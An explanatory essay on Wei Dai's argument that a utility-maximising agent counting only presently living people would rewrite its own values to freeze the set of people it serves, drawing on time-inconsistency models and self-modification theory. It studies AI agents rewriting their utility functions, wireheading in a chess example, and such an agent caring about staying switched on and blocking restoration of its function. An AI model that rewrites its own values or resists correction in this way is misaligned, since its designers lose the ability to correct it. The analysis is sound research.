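# Would an agent that counts only presently living people rewrite its own values?

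## The agent and the question

Preference utilitarianism is the moral theory that the best act is the one that best satisfies people's preferences overall. Anyone building a machine to act on this theory would have to decide whose preferences it counts. One answer that sounds reasonable is the people who exist at the time of each decision. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai (2010) argued that a machine built this way, if it could rewrite its own program, would immediately replace this rule with one that counts, from then on, only the people alive at the moment of the change.

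Dai, a computer engineer, posted the argument on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He told one commenter that he was not a utilitarian but had some sympathy for the view and wanted to see its most coherent form. Several readers thought the machine would be perfectly acceptable after rewriting its values, and at least one thought it would never rewrite them.

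### Changing the people instead of the world

The argument grew out of a question that a user called DanielLC asked in May 2007 on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. He asked whether, if the aim is to make people's preferences and the universe coincide, it wouldn't be much easier to change the preferences. Zinke's paper *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* likewise observes that one can change the facts to fit the preferences or the preferences to fit the facts. Preference utilitarians have mostly thought of the first strategy, but Zinke argues that in some cases changing the preference seems right.

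Dai turned DanielLC's question into a formula. Let w stand for a world-history, one complete course that the world might take. Each person i has a utility for w, written uᵢ(w), which is higher the better w suits that person's preferences. Then:

U(w) = the sum of uᵢ(w) over every person i who exists at any time in w.

U is an example of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible course of the world a number, with higher numbers meaning better by the agent's standard. Two kinds of utility are in play here, and it is easy to run them together: each person has one, and the agent has its own, which in this case is simply the total of theirs. (The total only makes sense if one person's 10 means the same as another's. That is a notorious difficulty in its own right, and the argument about self-modification takes the common scale for granted.)

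An agent rarely knows which outcome its act will bring about, so it ranks acts by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it behind has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes the umbrella.

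A very capable agent given the function U might kill everyone alive and create a new population whose wants are easier to meet. The dead would still belong to w, and their low scores would reduce the total, but enough contented new people would outweigh them. Or the agent might leave everyone alive and use its intelligence to persuade them to like the world as it is.

One commenter, HalFinney, was not alarmed by the persuasion route. He pointed out that people are probably hard to persuade beyond a certain point, and that plenty of old advice recommends learning to enjoy life as one finds it. Dai answered with a story in which an AI too weak to persuade humanity builds a smarter one to advise it. The smarter AI alters the first so that it is perfectly satisfied with the state of things. Both then shut down, and humanity goes on as before. Dai attributed this failure to a lack of reflective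 consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if, on examining its own utility function, it finds no reason by that function's own standard to replace it. The story also depends on self-modification, or something very close to it. Self-modification is an act by which an agent changes the program, and in particular the utility function, that will determine its later acts.

### The repair, and the rewrite that Dai predicted

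To block the replacement of humanity, Dai considered a different sum, over people who exist at the time of decision. He called it U′. Adding a subscript for the date, which he left out, makes its peculiarity easier to see:

U′ₜ(w) = the sum of uᵢ(w) over every person i alive at time t, the moment of decision.

An agent weighing a massacre at time t counts only the prospective victims. Their replacements add nothing to the total, however happy they might be, so the plan scores terribly.

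The persuasion route also needs the stipulation that the numbers reflect the preferences people hold at t, before the agent has influenced them. Another commenter, Stuart_Armstrong, proposed a similar rule, under which each decision should go by people's current preferences and disregard any change the decision makes to them. In his example, the agent would decide whether to industrialise a tribe by what the tribe's members want now. If it went ahead, it would use their new preferences from then on. JustinShovelain asked what would keep such an agent from immediately changing itself to care only about the preferences people have today.

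Dai had the same problem in mind for U′. People are born and die, so the list of those who count keeps changing, and the function changes with it. *Preference Satisfaction versus Desire Fulfilment*, a discussion on Felicifia, makes the same point about any moral theory that includes all the people on the planet at one time. As the demographic mix shifts, so do the preferences to be satisfied.

A machine able to look ahead and rewrite itself can do something about it, however. Suppose that the agent today foresees its own conduct in fifty years. It will then be spending resources on people who do not yet exist, and some of those resources could have gone to projects that matter to the people alive now. Measured by today's sum, that is a loss. (How large a loss depends on how far the two groups compete for the same things.) Dai concluded that the agent would notice this straight away and replace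 U′ with:

U″(w) = the sum of uᵢ(w) over every person i alive at T₀,

where T₀ is a constant, the date of the self-modification. The agent has struck out the word "now" and written in a date. However late it gets, T₀ stays where it is, so the later agent has no cause to make the same change again.

Dai granted that this agent would be reflectively consistent, but he disliked the result that the preferences of whoever was alive at an arbitrary moment would shape the whole future of the universe. T₀ is just the time when the agent happened to rewrite itself, and it has no moral significance. Yet a child born an hour later would never count, and neither would that child's descendants. Dai doubted that anyone drawn to utilitarianism would want to adopt this kind.

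Some readers were not persuaded. Wedrifid replied that U″ was the right outcome, and that it at least seemed coherent enough to put into practice without a catastrophic or absurd result. Jimmy also approved, because he wanted an AI to serve his own preferences and to count other people's only as far as he already cared about those people. Wei Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), a list of difficulties that he thinks others have been slow to recognise, has an entry for utilitarianism and links to the 2010 post.

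### Time inconsistency

If anything is wrong with U′, it is time inconsistency. An agent is time-inconsistent when it now wants its later self to act differently from how that later self will want to act, even though it has learned nothing new in between. A walker who plans to leave the umbrella at home but changes the plan on seeing black clouds is not time-inconsistent, because the clouds are new information.

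*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example with money. On Monday, a person considers a choice they will make on Tuesday, between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. They value a reward t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its face value, so a reward tomorrow is worth half and a reward the day after is worth a third. On Monday, the 16 is worth 8 to them and the 30 is worth 10, so they prefer to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth its full value and the 30 is worth 15, so they take the 16. Neither the offer nor their information has changed, and they could have predicted on Monday that they would make this choice, even though they preferred then to wait.

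Miller and Yampolskiy do not regard this as irrational by economists' usual definition, because the preferences on each day are orderly. Monday's self and Tuesday's self disagree much as two people might. But they also describe how an agent with such preferences could get its way by rewriting its utility function so that later selves use the weight 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the rewriting. If the person in the example could do this on Monday, then on Tuesday the immediate 16 would have a weight of one half and the 30 a weight of one third, giving 8 against 10, and Tuesday's self would wait. This is very nearly the change from U′ to U″, since both replace the present moment with a fixed date as the rule's reference point.

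*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a still closer analogue. It compares an agent that cares equally about everything within the next H steps, and not at all about anything beyond, with an agent that cares about everything up to one fixed date. The agent with the fixed date plans consistently, while the one with the moving horizon can do remarkably badly. In the paper's example, an agent with a two-step horizon can stop at any time and collect a reward that grows the longer it waits: 1/2 for stopping at once, 2/3 for stopping one step later, and so on. At the first step it decides to wait and collect the 2/3. At the second step a slightly larger reward has come within its horizon, so it waits again, and it goes on waiting forever without collecting anything.

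U′ gives people no weight until they are born and full weight after that, much as that agent gives rewards no weight until they come within its horizon. The comparison is inexact because the horizon moves forward with time whatever anyone does, whereas the set of living people changes through births and deaths, many of which a powerful agent could cause or prevent.

*Value drift*, a LessWrong reference entry, describes how the values of a person or an AI system can change over time, often in ways nobody originally intended. This report uses the term a little more narrowly, for change in an agent's values over time that its earlier values did not endorse. It is not obvious that an agent with U′ drifts at all. The line of its program that reads "count whoever is alive" stays the same every year, but the people it works for change. We can describe it as a single agent applying one constant standard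 to changing facts, or as a succession of agents with different standards, each handing over to the next, and which description we choose matters a good deal.

### Two agents that leave out the unborn

The description "counts only presently living people" fits two different agents. An updating agent, which has U′, checks who is alive at each decision and counts those people. A frozen agent, which has U″, counts only the people who were alive at one fixed date. Both agents count the same people on that date, but afterwards the updating agent adds people who are born and drops people who die, while the frozen agent's list stays the same.

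| | Someone not yet born | The same person after birth | Someone alive at T₀ who has since died |
|---|---|---|---|
| U (everyone who ever exists in w) | counts | counts | counts |
| Updating agent, U′ | does not count | counts | does not count |
| Frozen agent, U″ | does not count | does not count | counts |

The updating agent ignores future people until they are born, while the frozen agent ignores them even after that. The updating agent may neglect to prepare for new people, but once they are born it serves them as fully as anyone else. It stops counting people on the day they die. The frozen agent continues to serve everyone on its original list, even though, barring great advances in medicine, they will all be dead about 120 years after T₀.

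Even "alive" needs a careful definition. A commenter called arbimote imagined an agent that saves a patient by cryonic preservation, cooling the body in the hope of reviving it later. The patient has no current preferences while in storage, so an agent that considers only current preferences could disregard the patient altogether. The builders of either agent would have to specify how it should treat such people.

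### Counting welfare or counting preferences

What the frozen agent would do for its dead depends on what it counts about people, which might be their welfare or their preferences. Welfare is how well people's lives go for them, and on the simplest version that means how much happiness and suffering their lives contain. Preferences can be about anything. In everyday life the difference is often small. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Brian Tomasik estimates that his own selfish preferences match his happiness about 90% of the time. His exceptions include people who would refuse to enter a machine that supplied endless bliss, and a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling.

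The difference matters a lot for an agent choosing the long-run future, because preferences can outlive the people who have them. Someone may want to be cremated, or want the family farm to stay in the family, or want the human race to be flourishing in a thousand years. Philosophers disagree about whether granting such a wish does the dead person any good, but a frozen agent that counts preferences can act on it anyway. If the agent counts only happiness and suffering, then once the last person on its list dies, it scores every possible future the same and has no reason to prefer a thriving civilisation to an empty planet.

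Preferences can also include concern for other people, even people who do not exist yet. Expected utility theory does not require an agent's preferences to be selfish, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who would rather die than let his child die. wedrifid was reassured about U″ mainly because many people alive at T₀ care about those who will come after them, so an agent that serves the living indirectly serves their descendants too. Another comment under *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* made the stronger claim that what present people care about already includes everything that deserves consideration, and that adding future people separately would be as arbitrary as adding the goals of some random machine.

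That comfort depends on the goodwill of the people the agent counts. People born later would get what their predecessors wanted for them, which might be generous, or might be a religion and customs they had come to detest. If the agent served welfare instead of preferences, it would help people born later only when doing so made someone it counts happier.

Dai wrote his formulas for preferences, but his argument that the agent would rewrite itself applies to welfare with little change, since an updating agent of either kind will come to serve people it does not count today. The two versions can differ, however, in how much the living could lose to the newcomers. If the agent serves preferences, parents who want their children's happiness most of all lose very little when it begins to work for the children.

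### Would it rewrite itself?

The question is what an updating agent would do when it became able to change its own utility function. Dai answers that it would immediately freeze its list of people. By its current values, a later self that serves people not on today's list is worse than one that doesn't, and the agent can modify itself to ensure it becomes the better one.

The opposite answer is that an agent built to serve whoever is alive would have no reason to change a later self that did the same. Mitchell_Porter, commenting on the post, wrote that an agent would have to be badly programmed to rewrite its values in this way, since U′ and U″ are different functions and "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on the time. The answer also matters to presentists in ethics, who hold that only people who exist at the time of decision count. If Dai is right, anyone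 who acted on their view and could bind future decisions would have a motive to abandon it for a narrower one.

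## What the agent gains by fixing the list of people it counts

Wei Dai's one-sentence case for the rewrite is that the agent does better by its current utility function if it changes that function than if it keeps it. This argument depends on several steps, and people who reject the conclusion usually accept most of them.

Suppose an updating agent becomes able to change its own program today, at time 0. Today's function, U′₀, ranks every possible future, but the agent can't choose a whole future at once. Later versions of the agent will choose most of the acts that shape the future. If the program stays as it is, the version running in fifty years will choose by U′₅₀, which counts a largely different set of people. Today's agent can foresee this, and it can replace that version with one that has the same knowledge and abilities but keeps using U′₀ for ever.

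The two possible successors would face the same options. The frozen successor would choose the best ones by U′₀, while the updating one would choose the best by whatever function it had at the time. Their choices would sometimes match, but when they differed, the updating successor would do worse by U′₀.

To put this as an inequality, let a policy be a full set of instructions for what to do in every situation that might come up. Write V₀(π) for the expected value of U′₀ if the successor follows policy π, given what the agent believes at time 0. Let F be the frozen successor's policy and G the updating successor's. Then:

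V₀(F) = the maximum of V₀(π) over every available policy π ≥ V₀(G).

The inequality holds because G is one of the policies available to the frozen successor, which would have followed G if nothing scored higher. The frozen successor has fixed values but can still change its beliefs, and its policy covers every situation, so it can respond to news as well as the updating successor can.

The agent gains by fixing the list only if there is some chance that the two successors would choose differently in a way that matters to people alive at time 0. Otherwise the two options tie, and the agent has no reason to fix the list. Suppose the updating successor would paint a nursery yellow for children born in 2070. If nobody alive at time 0 minds the colour, the agent loses nothing by letting the list update. It does lose something if the successor would spend on the nursery what it could have spent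 on those people in their old age.

The argument assumes that the modification requires no resources and works as intended, and that the agent correctly foresees how its later self will choose. It also assumes that both successors would have the same options, which might be false if, for example, people sabotaged a machine that had excluded their future children. Finally, it assumes that U′₀ is the right function for judging the change, which Mitchell_Porter disputes.

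### Ann, Ben and 100 units

A small constructed example shows how large the gain can be. The agent has 100 units of a good to distribute over two periods. Ann is alive in both periods. Ben is alive only in period 1, and he is born whatever the agent does. Each person's welfare in a period is the square root of what they consume in it, so 25 units give a welfare of 5 and 100 units give only 10. Because each additional unit adds less welfare, an even split is best between people or periods that count equally.

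Only Ann counts by the period-0 standard, and her score is her welfare in period 0 plus her welfare in period 1. A frozen agent keeps to that standard throughout. It gives Ann 50 units in each period and Ben nothing, so her score is √50 + √50 = 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.14.

An updating agent will count Ben as soon as he is born, and in period 1 it will divide whatever remains equally between Ann and Ben. Its choice in period 0 depends on whether it foresees this. A naive planner assumes that its later self will carry out today's plan, so it begins as the frozen agent does, giving Ann 50 units and reserving another 50 for her. In period 1, she gets only 25 of the reserved 50, so her total is 7.07 + 5 = 12.07.

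A sophisticated planner predicts what its later self will do and plans around it. If it gives Ann x units now, 100 − x will remain, and she will get half of that. So it chooses x to maximise

√x + √((100 − x)/2).

Giving Ann slightly more in period 0 raises her welfare in that period at the rate 1/(2√x) and lowers her welfare in period 1 at the rate 1/(2√2 × √(100 − x)). The two rates are equal when 100 − x is half of x, so x is about 66.7. Ann then gets 66.7 units in period 0 and 16.7 in period 1. Her welfare is about 8.16 in period 0 and 4.08 in period 1, and the unrounded values add up to about 12.25.

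| | Ann, period 0 | Ann, period 1 | Ben, period 1 | Ann's total welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.14 | 0 |
| Sophisticated updating agent | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 12.25 | 4.08 |
| Naive updating agent | 50 | 25 | 25 | 12.07 | 5 |

Foresight is bad for Ben even if the agent cannot modify itself. The sophisticated agent rushes goods to Ann before Ben arrives, and he ends up with a third less than the naive agent would have given him.

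We can also measure the gain from freezing in units. A frozen agent with B units gives Ann B/2 in each period, for a total of √(2B). The sophisticated agent's total is 12.25, or √150, which a frozen agent reaches with only 75 units. So the sophisticated agent in period 0 would give up as much as 25 of its 100 units to become frozen. The naive agent has slightly more to gain from freezing, but it would give up nothing because it wrongly expects to reach 14.14 anyway. Dai's prediction therefore applies only to an agent that knows how it will act later.

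The price rises with the number of newcomers. If n people join Ann in period 1, she will get only 1/(n + 1) of what remains. The same steps put the sophisticated agent's best total at the square root of 100 × (1 + 1/(n + 1)), and the most it would give up at

50 − 50/(n + 1).

With one newcomer, this is 25, and with nine it is 45. It never reaches 50, because the agent can always give Ann all 100 units in period 0. That yields a welfare of 10, which a frozen agent could achieve with 50 units.

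If several people like Ann exist at the start and all live through both periods, the agent would give up as much as 50 units times the newcomers' share of the period-1 population to fix its list. If only one person in a hundred is new, that is just half a unit. The motive therefore looks weak over a short period, but it strengthens over longer ones, since practically everyone will be a newcomer after two centuries.

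### Planners whose preferences shift

Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, using one person's spending in place of a population. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined someone who has a fixed stock to consume over a given period and chooses the plan that looks best today. He concluded that this person generally wouldn't stick to the plan if free to reconsider it later, even if everything turned out as expected.

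In Strotz's model, a person at date τ values a plan by adding up the satisfaction it brings at each date t, multiplied by a weight λ(t − τ) that depends on how far off t is. He distinguished this from a weight attached to the calendar date itself. Someone may look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because the day is close, or because it is their birthday. If closeness matters, the weight changes as the day approaches, usually growing, whereas a weight based only on the birthday stays the same. An updating agent's weights also change, because they depend on when it is deciding, and freezing replaces them with weights that don't.

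Shifting weights do no harm if the weight falls by the same proportion with every year of distance, a case Strotz called harmony. The weight of 1957 relative to 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a person who reconsiders the old plan will confirm it. With any other pattern, the person will later abandon some plans.

People who don't notice this about themselves make plans and break them, and Strotz called them spendthrifts. Those who do notice can restrict their later choices, which he called precommitment, or settle for the best plan they will actually follow, which he called consistent planning. His examples of precommitment include joining the army and Christmas savings clubs with poor returns. He had his own university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, which meant giving up interest he could have used.

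Strotz did not think the conflict itself was plainly irrational, but he thought a rational person would take it into account, which spendthrifts fail to do. A man can rationally abandon yesterday's plan because his weights have changed, and also rationally try to commit himself to today's plan. The same is true of the updating agent, which is right to feed Ben according to its values in period 1 and right to prevent this according to its values in period 0. Strotz held that under certainty people will always prefer precommitment when they can get it. He thought it was rare because of risk. People don't know what they will want or what opportunities will arise, and they will give something up to keep their options open. Dai's agent has far less of this problem if its foresight is as good as the argument assumes.

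Towards the end of the paper, Strotz moved from weighting dates to weighting people. He described a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the yearly income from an estate. Each brother cares about all of them, though not equally. Every year the eldest dies and the next in line takes over, with his own favourites. The current head can put the estate into an irrevocable trust. Otherwise, he can be extra generous to his favourites now because they will be out of favour later. The sophisticated agent's 66.7 units for Ann correspond to this extra generosity, and self-modification corresponds to the trust.

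Generosity now isn't always the best response, however. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, compared the two kinds of planner over a lifetime with almost any pattern of weights. They found that the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In Ann's case, half of whatever the agent saves for her will go to Ben. That makes saving wasteful, but it also leaves her short in period 1, so she needs the savings more. When welfare is the square root of consumption, the waste matters more, and the sophisticated agent saves 33.3 units where the naive one saves 50. If welfare is the logarithm of consumption, the two effects cancel and both agents save 50, as Robert Pollak had shown in 1968 for a lone consumer. If extra consumption loses its value faster still, as when welfare is −1/c for consumption c, the sophisticated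 agent saves more than the naive one, about 58.6 units. (Strictly, the theorem concerns dates that all have weights above zero, so Ben's consumption takes the place of a third date whose weight in period 0 is vanishingly small.) In all three versions the sophisticated agent would give up between 25 and 32 units to be frozen.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a naive agent loses much more. At the first of three steps, the agent weights the rewards from the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it will weight the remaining two rewards by 3 and 1. It can take a reward of 4 at the first step and stop, which is worth 8 by the first-step weights, or it can take a reward of 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take a reward of 3 at the second step, for a first-step total of 5, or a reward of 1 followed by a reward of 3, for a total of 9. The naive agent continues because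 it expects to get the 9. At the second step, however, the immediate 3 is worth 9 under its new weights and the alternative is worth 6, so it takes the 3 and ends up with 5. The sophisticated agent works backwards from the second-step choice, sees that it would not get the 9, and stops at the first step with 8. An agent could get the 9 only if it could bind its later self to the original plan.

Working backwards doesn't always give a unique answer. Lattimore and Hutter return to their agent with a two-step horizon, the one that waits forever for a growing reward, and ask what it should do once it takes its own future choices into account. If it expects to stop at the next step, it should wait now, because 2/3 is more than 1/2. If it expects to wait at the next step, it should stop now. Both patterns are self-confirming, and the agent's weights don't determine which one it will follow. Lattimore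 and Hutter count this as another reason to avoid shifting weights.

Consistent planning can also be wasteful by everybody's standards. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, a survey chapter for a handbook of utility theory, shows this for people who discount hyperbolically, whose weights drop steeply at first and then level off. For any consistent plan such a person makes, there is another plan that all of their successive selves would prefer. The same is true in the case of Ann and Ben. The sophisticated agent gives Ann 66.7 units in period 0 and 16.7 in period 1, an uneven split that does her no good in itself, and gives Ben 16.7. If it gave Ann 40 units in each period and Ben 20, her total welfare would rise from 12.25 to 12.65 and his from 4.08 to 4.47. The period-0 and period-1 agents would both prefer this, but they can't achieve it without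 some form of commitment, because an updating agent that reached period 1 with 60 units would give Ann and Ben 30 each.

Part of what the agent gains by freezing the list takes nothing from Ben. If he kept his 16.7 units and Ann's 83.3 were spread evenly over the two periods, her total would rise from 12.25 to 12.91, about a third of the full improvement to 14.14. The other two thirds come from giving Ben's units to Ann. An agent that cares only about Ann and can design its successor however it likes will take both gains.

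### When later weights agree with earlier ones

Strotz's harmony case assumes that the same pattern of weights slides along with the present. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, dropped that assumption and let the agent have any weights at all at each step. They then worked out exactly which agents would never want to change their plans, whatever environment they found themselves in. Write dₜᵏ for the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

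dₜᵏ = αₖ × dₜ¹ for every t from k onwards.

The weights at any later step must be the original weights multiplied by one common factor. An agent that halves all its weights will choose as it did before, because halving every score leaves the order of the options unchanged. This proves one direction of the result.

For the other direction, they consider an agent with only two options, a reward of r at one date or a reward of 1 at a later date. It should take the early reward if r is greater than the later date's weight divided by the earlier date's. If this ratio changes as time passes, some value of r lies between the old ratio and the new one, and for that r the agent will decide one way beforehand and the other way when the time comes. Miller and Yampolskiy's example, with 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, is such a case. On Monday the weights on the two days are 1/2 and 1/3, a ratio of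 0.67, and on Tuesday they are 1 and 1/2, a ratio of 0.5. The ratio of the rewards, 16 to 30, is 0.53, which is between the two.

The condition carries over from dates to people. (This extension is the reference's own. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem is only about dates, and Strotz did not work out a condition for his brothers.) Let the agent at time t give person i a weight aᵢ(t), and rank futures by the sum of aᵢ(t) × uᵢ(w). It will agree with its time-0 self about every possible choice if and only if there is a positive number αₜ such that

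aᵢ(t) = αₜ × aᵢ(0)

for every person i whose utility it can still affect. The proof works as before, with two people in place of two dates.

A birth violates the condition. Ann's weight is 1 both before and after Ben is born, so the common factor would have to be 1. But Ben's weight goes from 0 to 1, and no number multiplied by 0 gives 1. The two versions of the agent must therefore disagree about some choices. For example, if the choice were between one unit of welfare for Ann and two for Ben, the period-0 agent would help Ann and the period-1 agent would help Ben.

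Whether a death breaks Lattimore and Hutter's condition depends on whether the agent counts only welfare or also preferences. The updating agent drops a person's weight from 1 to 0 when they die. If it counts only welfare, this makes no difference, because it can no longer affect that person's welfare. The condition leaves out dates that have passed for the same reason. If the agent counts preferences, the dead person may have wanted the farm to stay in the family, and the agent can still save the farm or sell it, so the death breaks the condition just as a birth does.

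An agent that breaks the condition would disagree with its earlier self in some possible situation, but it may never meet such a situation. Lattimore and Hutter measure the actual damage as "regret", the value of today's best plan minus the value of what a naive agent will end up doing, both by today's weights. In their three-step example the regret is 9 − 5 = 4. For Ann it is 14.14 − 12.07 = 2.07, which is exactly what a naive agent would gain by freezing. They also prove that the regret cannot exceed a total obtained by adding up the changes in the weights, so it is small for an agent whose weights hardly change. Similarly, when one person in a hundred is new, the agent would give up only half a unit to freeze its list of people.

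### Why at once, and why only once

Dai wrote that the agent would notice the advantage immediately. It has reason to act quickly because each birth adds someone to the list of people it counts. Suppose the agent in Ann's world could rewrite itself in either period and waited until period 1. By then it would also count Ben, so the list it fixed would include both of them. Fixing the list at that point is worthless by the period-0 standard.

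If a third person, Cara, is born in period 2, the agent in period 1 would want to fix the list at Ann and Ben to keep her off it, just as in period 0 it wanted to keep Ben off. Every version of the agent has a reason to freeze the list with its own date in the formula, and whichever acts first gets its way. T₀ is an arbitrary date, but it matters so much because it is the first moment at which some version of the agent is able to freeze the list. If the agent were sure that nobody would be born in the next hour, it could wait an hour and lose nothing, but in a population of billions births are so frequent that it could hardly wait a second.

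After the change, the same inequality gives the agent a reason not to modify itself again. It now judges any further modification by U″, and the successor that does best by U″ is one that keeps using it. Suppose the frozen agent is in period 1 with 50 units, and Ben has just arrived. If it keeps its program, Ann gets all 50 units and her welfare for the period is 7.07. If it went back to updating its list, she would get 25 and her welfare would be 5, and the agent would not now count Ben's welfare of 5. The agent's weights now satisfy the proportionality condition with a common factor of 1 at every date, and Lattimore and Hutter show that naive planning, sophisticated planning and the best plan coincide for such an agent.

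Self-modification differs from most of the commitments Strotz had in mind. He opened his paper with Ulysses asking his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The ropes hold Ulysses in place, but he still wants to go to the Sirens. Strotz expected people who bind themselves to regret it later, at least for a while, since otherwise they would have had no reason to do it. An agent that fixes its list changes what it will want, so it never wants to undo the commitment.

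An updating agent that did not freeze its list would not later see this as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a woman who means to save for her retirement but prefers one more small indulgence each time she has a chance to save. She plans against the indulgences beforehand and soon regrets them afterwards, so most people would say that she would be better off if something prevented them. The updating agent, by contrast, is glad to have fed Ben once he is alive, and it stays glad for as long as he lives. The case for commitment in Ann's world therefore rests entirely on what the agent prefers in period 0.

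### The "simple hack"

The same argument came up in the comments on Dai's post against Stuart_Armstrong's rule that each decision should follow people's current preferences. He called the rule a "simple hack" to stop a machine from tampering with those preferences, and he added a large penalty for deaths.

JustinShovelain asked what would stop such a machine from permanently fixing on today's preferences, and gave two reasons why it would favor doing so. The change would score very well by people's current utility functions, and it would have little tendency to alter those functions. The hack fails as a safeguard because of the second reason. It removes the appeal of acts that work by altering people, but the machine would be altering only itself.

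The exchange also shows that the argument doesn't depend on births. The members of Stuart_Armstrong's tribe could be the same people before and after industrialisation. Even then, the machine can foresee that it will stop serving their current wishes, the only ones it now counts, and start serving new ones that have no weight today. Under the condition on weights, a change of mind is like a death and a birth together. LauraABJ, another commenter, thought this was a far worse problem than the differences between generations. Her example was a heroin addict, who really does prefer heroin to a normal life while addicted. But she also thought that tying the machine to the preferences of unaltered humans living today would leave people no room to grow.

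Stuart_Armstrong conceded fairly readily that the hack failed. When JustinShovelain asked whether he would be less confident in simple hacks next time, he answered "Slightly", and said he had been counting on the comments to improve this one. He told arbimote, who had raised the problem of frozen patients, that the hack was well defined but didn't work, at least not in the naive way he had hoped. He also said that an earlier version for "one-shot oracle machines" had done reasonably well. That makes sense if such a machine makes a single decision, because it then has no later self to disagree with.

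Stuart_Armstrong (2017) returned to the subject seven years later in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*. He described an agent with two sources of reward, whose weights fade with distance in time, one slowly and the other fast. The agent makes long-term plans for the slow-fading reward and drops them whenever the fast-fading one comes within reach, as people do with food or drugs. He called freezing the agent's present weights the most obvious remedy. Vanessa Kosoy commented that this seemed correct by definition, because an agent that has to design another agent now will usually do best, by its current utility function, to give the new agent that same function.

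Stuart_Armstrong was less satisfied with it, because the agent would in practice give up the fast-fading reward, one of the two things it enjoys. If the weight of that reward halves every turn while the weight of the other falls by one per cent, then from today's standpoint the slow-fading reward counts over 900 times as much ten turns ahead. An agent that froze today's weights would still be using that ratio when the tenth turn arrived.

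## Which utility function judges the change

Mitchell_Porter objects that only a badly programmed agent would rewrite itself. This objection depends on an ambiguity in Wei Dai's phrase "current utility function". U′ and U″ assign different utilities to the same future over time, so they also assign different expected utilities to the same act.

He is right that the phrase is ambiguous. In Ann and Ben's world, it could mean the agent's function in period 0, which counts only Ann, or the rule "count whoever is alive", which stays the same when Ben is born. But the rule alone can't judge the rewrite, because it scores the same future differently in different periods. Suppose Ann gets 50 units in period 0, and she and Ben get 25 each in period 1. The rule gives this future 12.07 when applied in period 0 and 17.07 when applied in period 1, because Ben's welfare of 5 then counts. Before the agent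 can compare two futures, its designer has to decide which of these scores to use or how to combine them.

An anonymous commenter replied to Mitchell_Porter that an agent trying to satisfy the rule over all time would be concerning itself with people who do not exist yet, which its utility function rules out. The commenter concluded that it could make sense for such an agent to fix its list at the people alive now, if that would satisfy those people best.

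### Three ways to value a future self

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) presents a formal model that separates the possible meanings. At each step t, the agent chooses an act in the world and the utility function it will have at step t + 1. It then receives a percept, which is what it observes next. The history hₖ is the record of its acts and percepts up to step k, and a utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1.

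The agent multiplies each of these numbers by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, then adds up the results over all future steps. This is Strotz's harmony case, so discounting alone never makes the agent change its plans. Any disagreement between the agent and its later self must come from a change in u.

Everitt and colleagues define three value functions, or ways of working out what a policy is worth. They differ in which utility function scores each future step and in who the agent expects to choose its later actions.

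| Value function | What the agent adds up, for every step k from t onwards | Who chooses the later acts in its forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₖ₊₁(hₖ) | The policy it has now |
| Ignorant | γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ) | The policy it has now |
| Realistic | γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ) | Whatever policy it will have at step k |

A hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have just after acting. Ignorant and realistic agents use today's function, uₜ, throughout. The ignorant agent evaluates its options as if its present policy would choose all its later acts, while the realistic agent takes into account that a changed function will lead to different acts. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could understand self-modification perfectly and still rank its options by the ignorant value function.

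Their running example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility function, u₁, is the reward it receives at each step, which depends on making legal moves and winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace u₁ with a function that always returns 1.

A hedonistic agent types the command, and Theorem 14 shows that this is the best it can do in any environment. No step can be worth more than 1, so no future can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, the maximum is 10. Installing the constant function achieves this maximum, so no other policy can do better. After that, the agent no longer cares about chess, though it may care a great deal about staying switched on and keeping anyone from changing the function back. The result also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts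 its later acts, because the constant function gives each of them a value of 1.

An ignorant agent is indifferent about whether to type the command. Theorem 15 compares two policies that differ only in which successor they install at one step. Both take the same action in the world at that step, so the agent expects the same percepts and assigns them the same utility. In both cases it forecasts later steps using its present policy and ignores the successor it installed, so the two utility totals are equal. The chess player expects to go on playing well after typing the command, and it would be just as indifferent to a change that wrecked its own circuits.

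A realistic agent does not use the command. Its successor would score 1 whether it won or lost, so it would have no reason to look for good moves, which is a loss by u₁. More generally, by Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is the best one by u₁, every later policy it adopts will also act in the best way by u₁.

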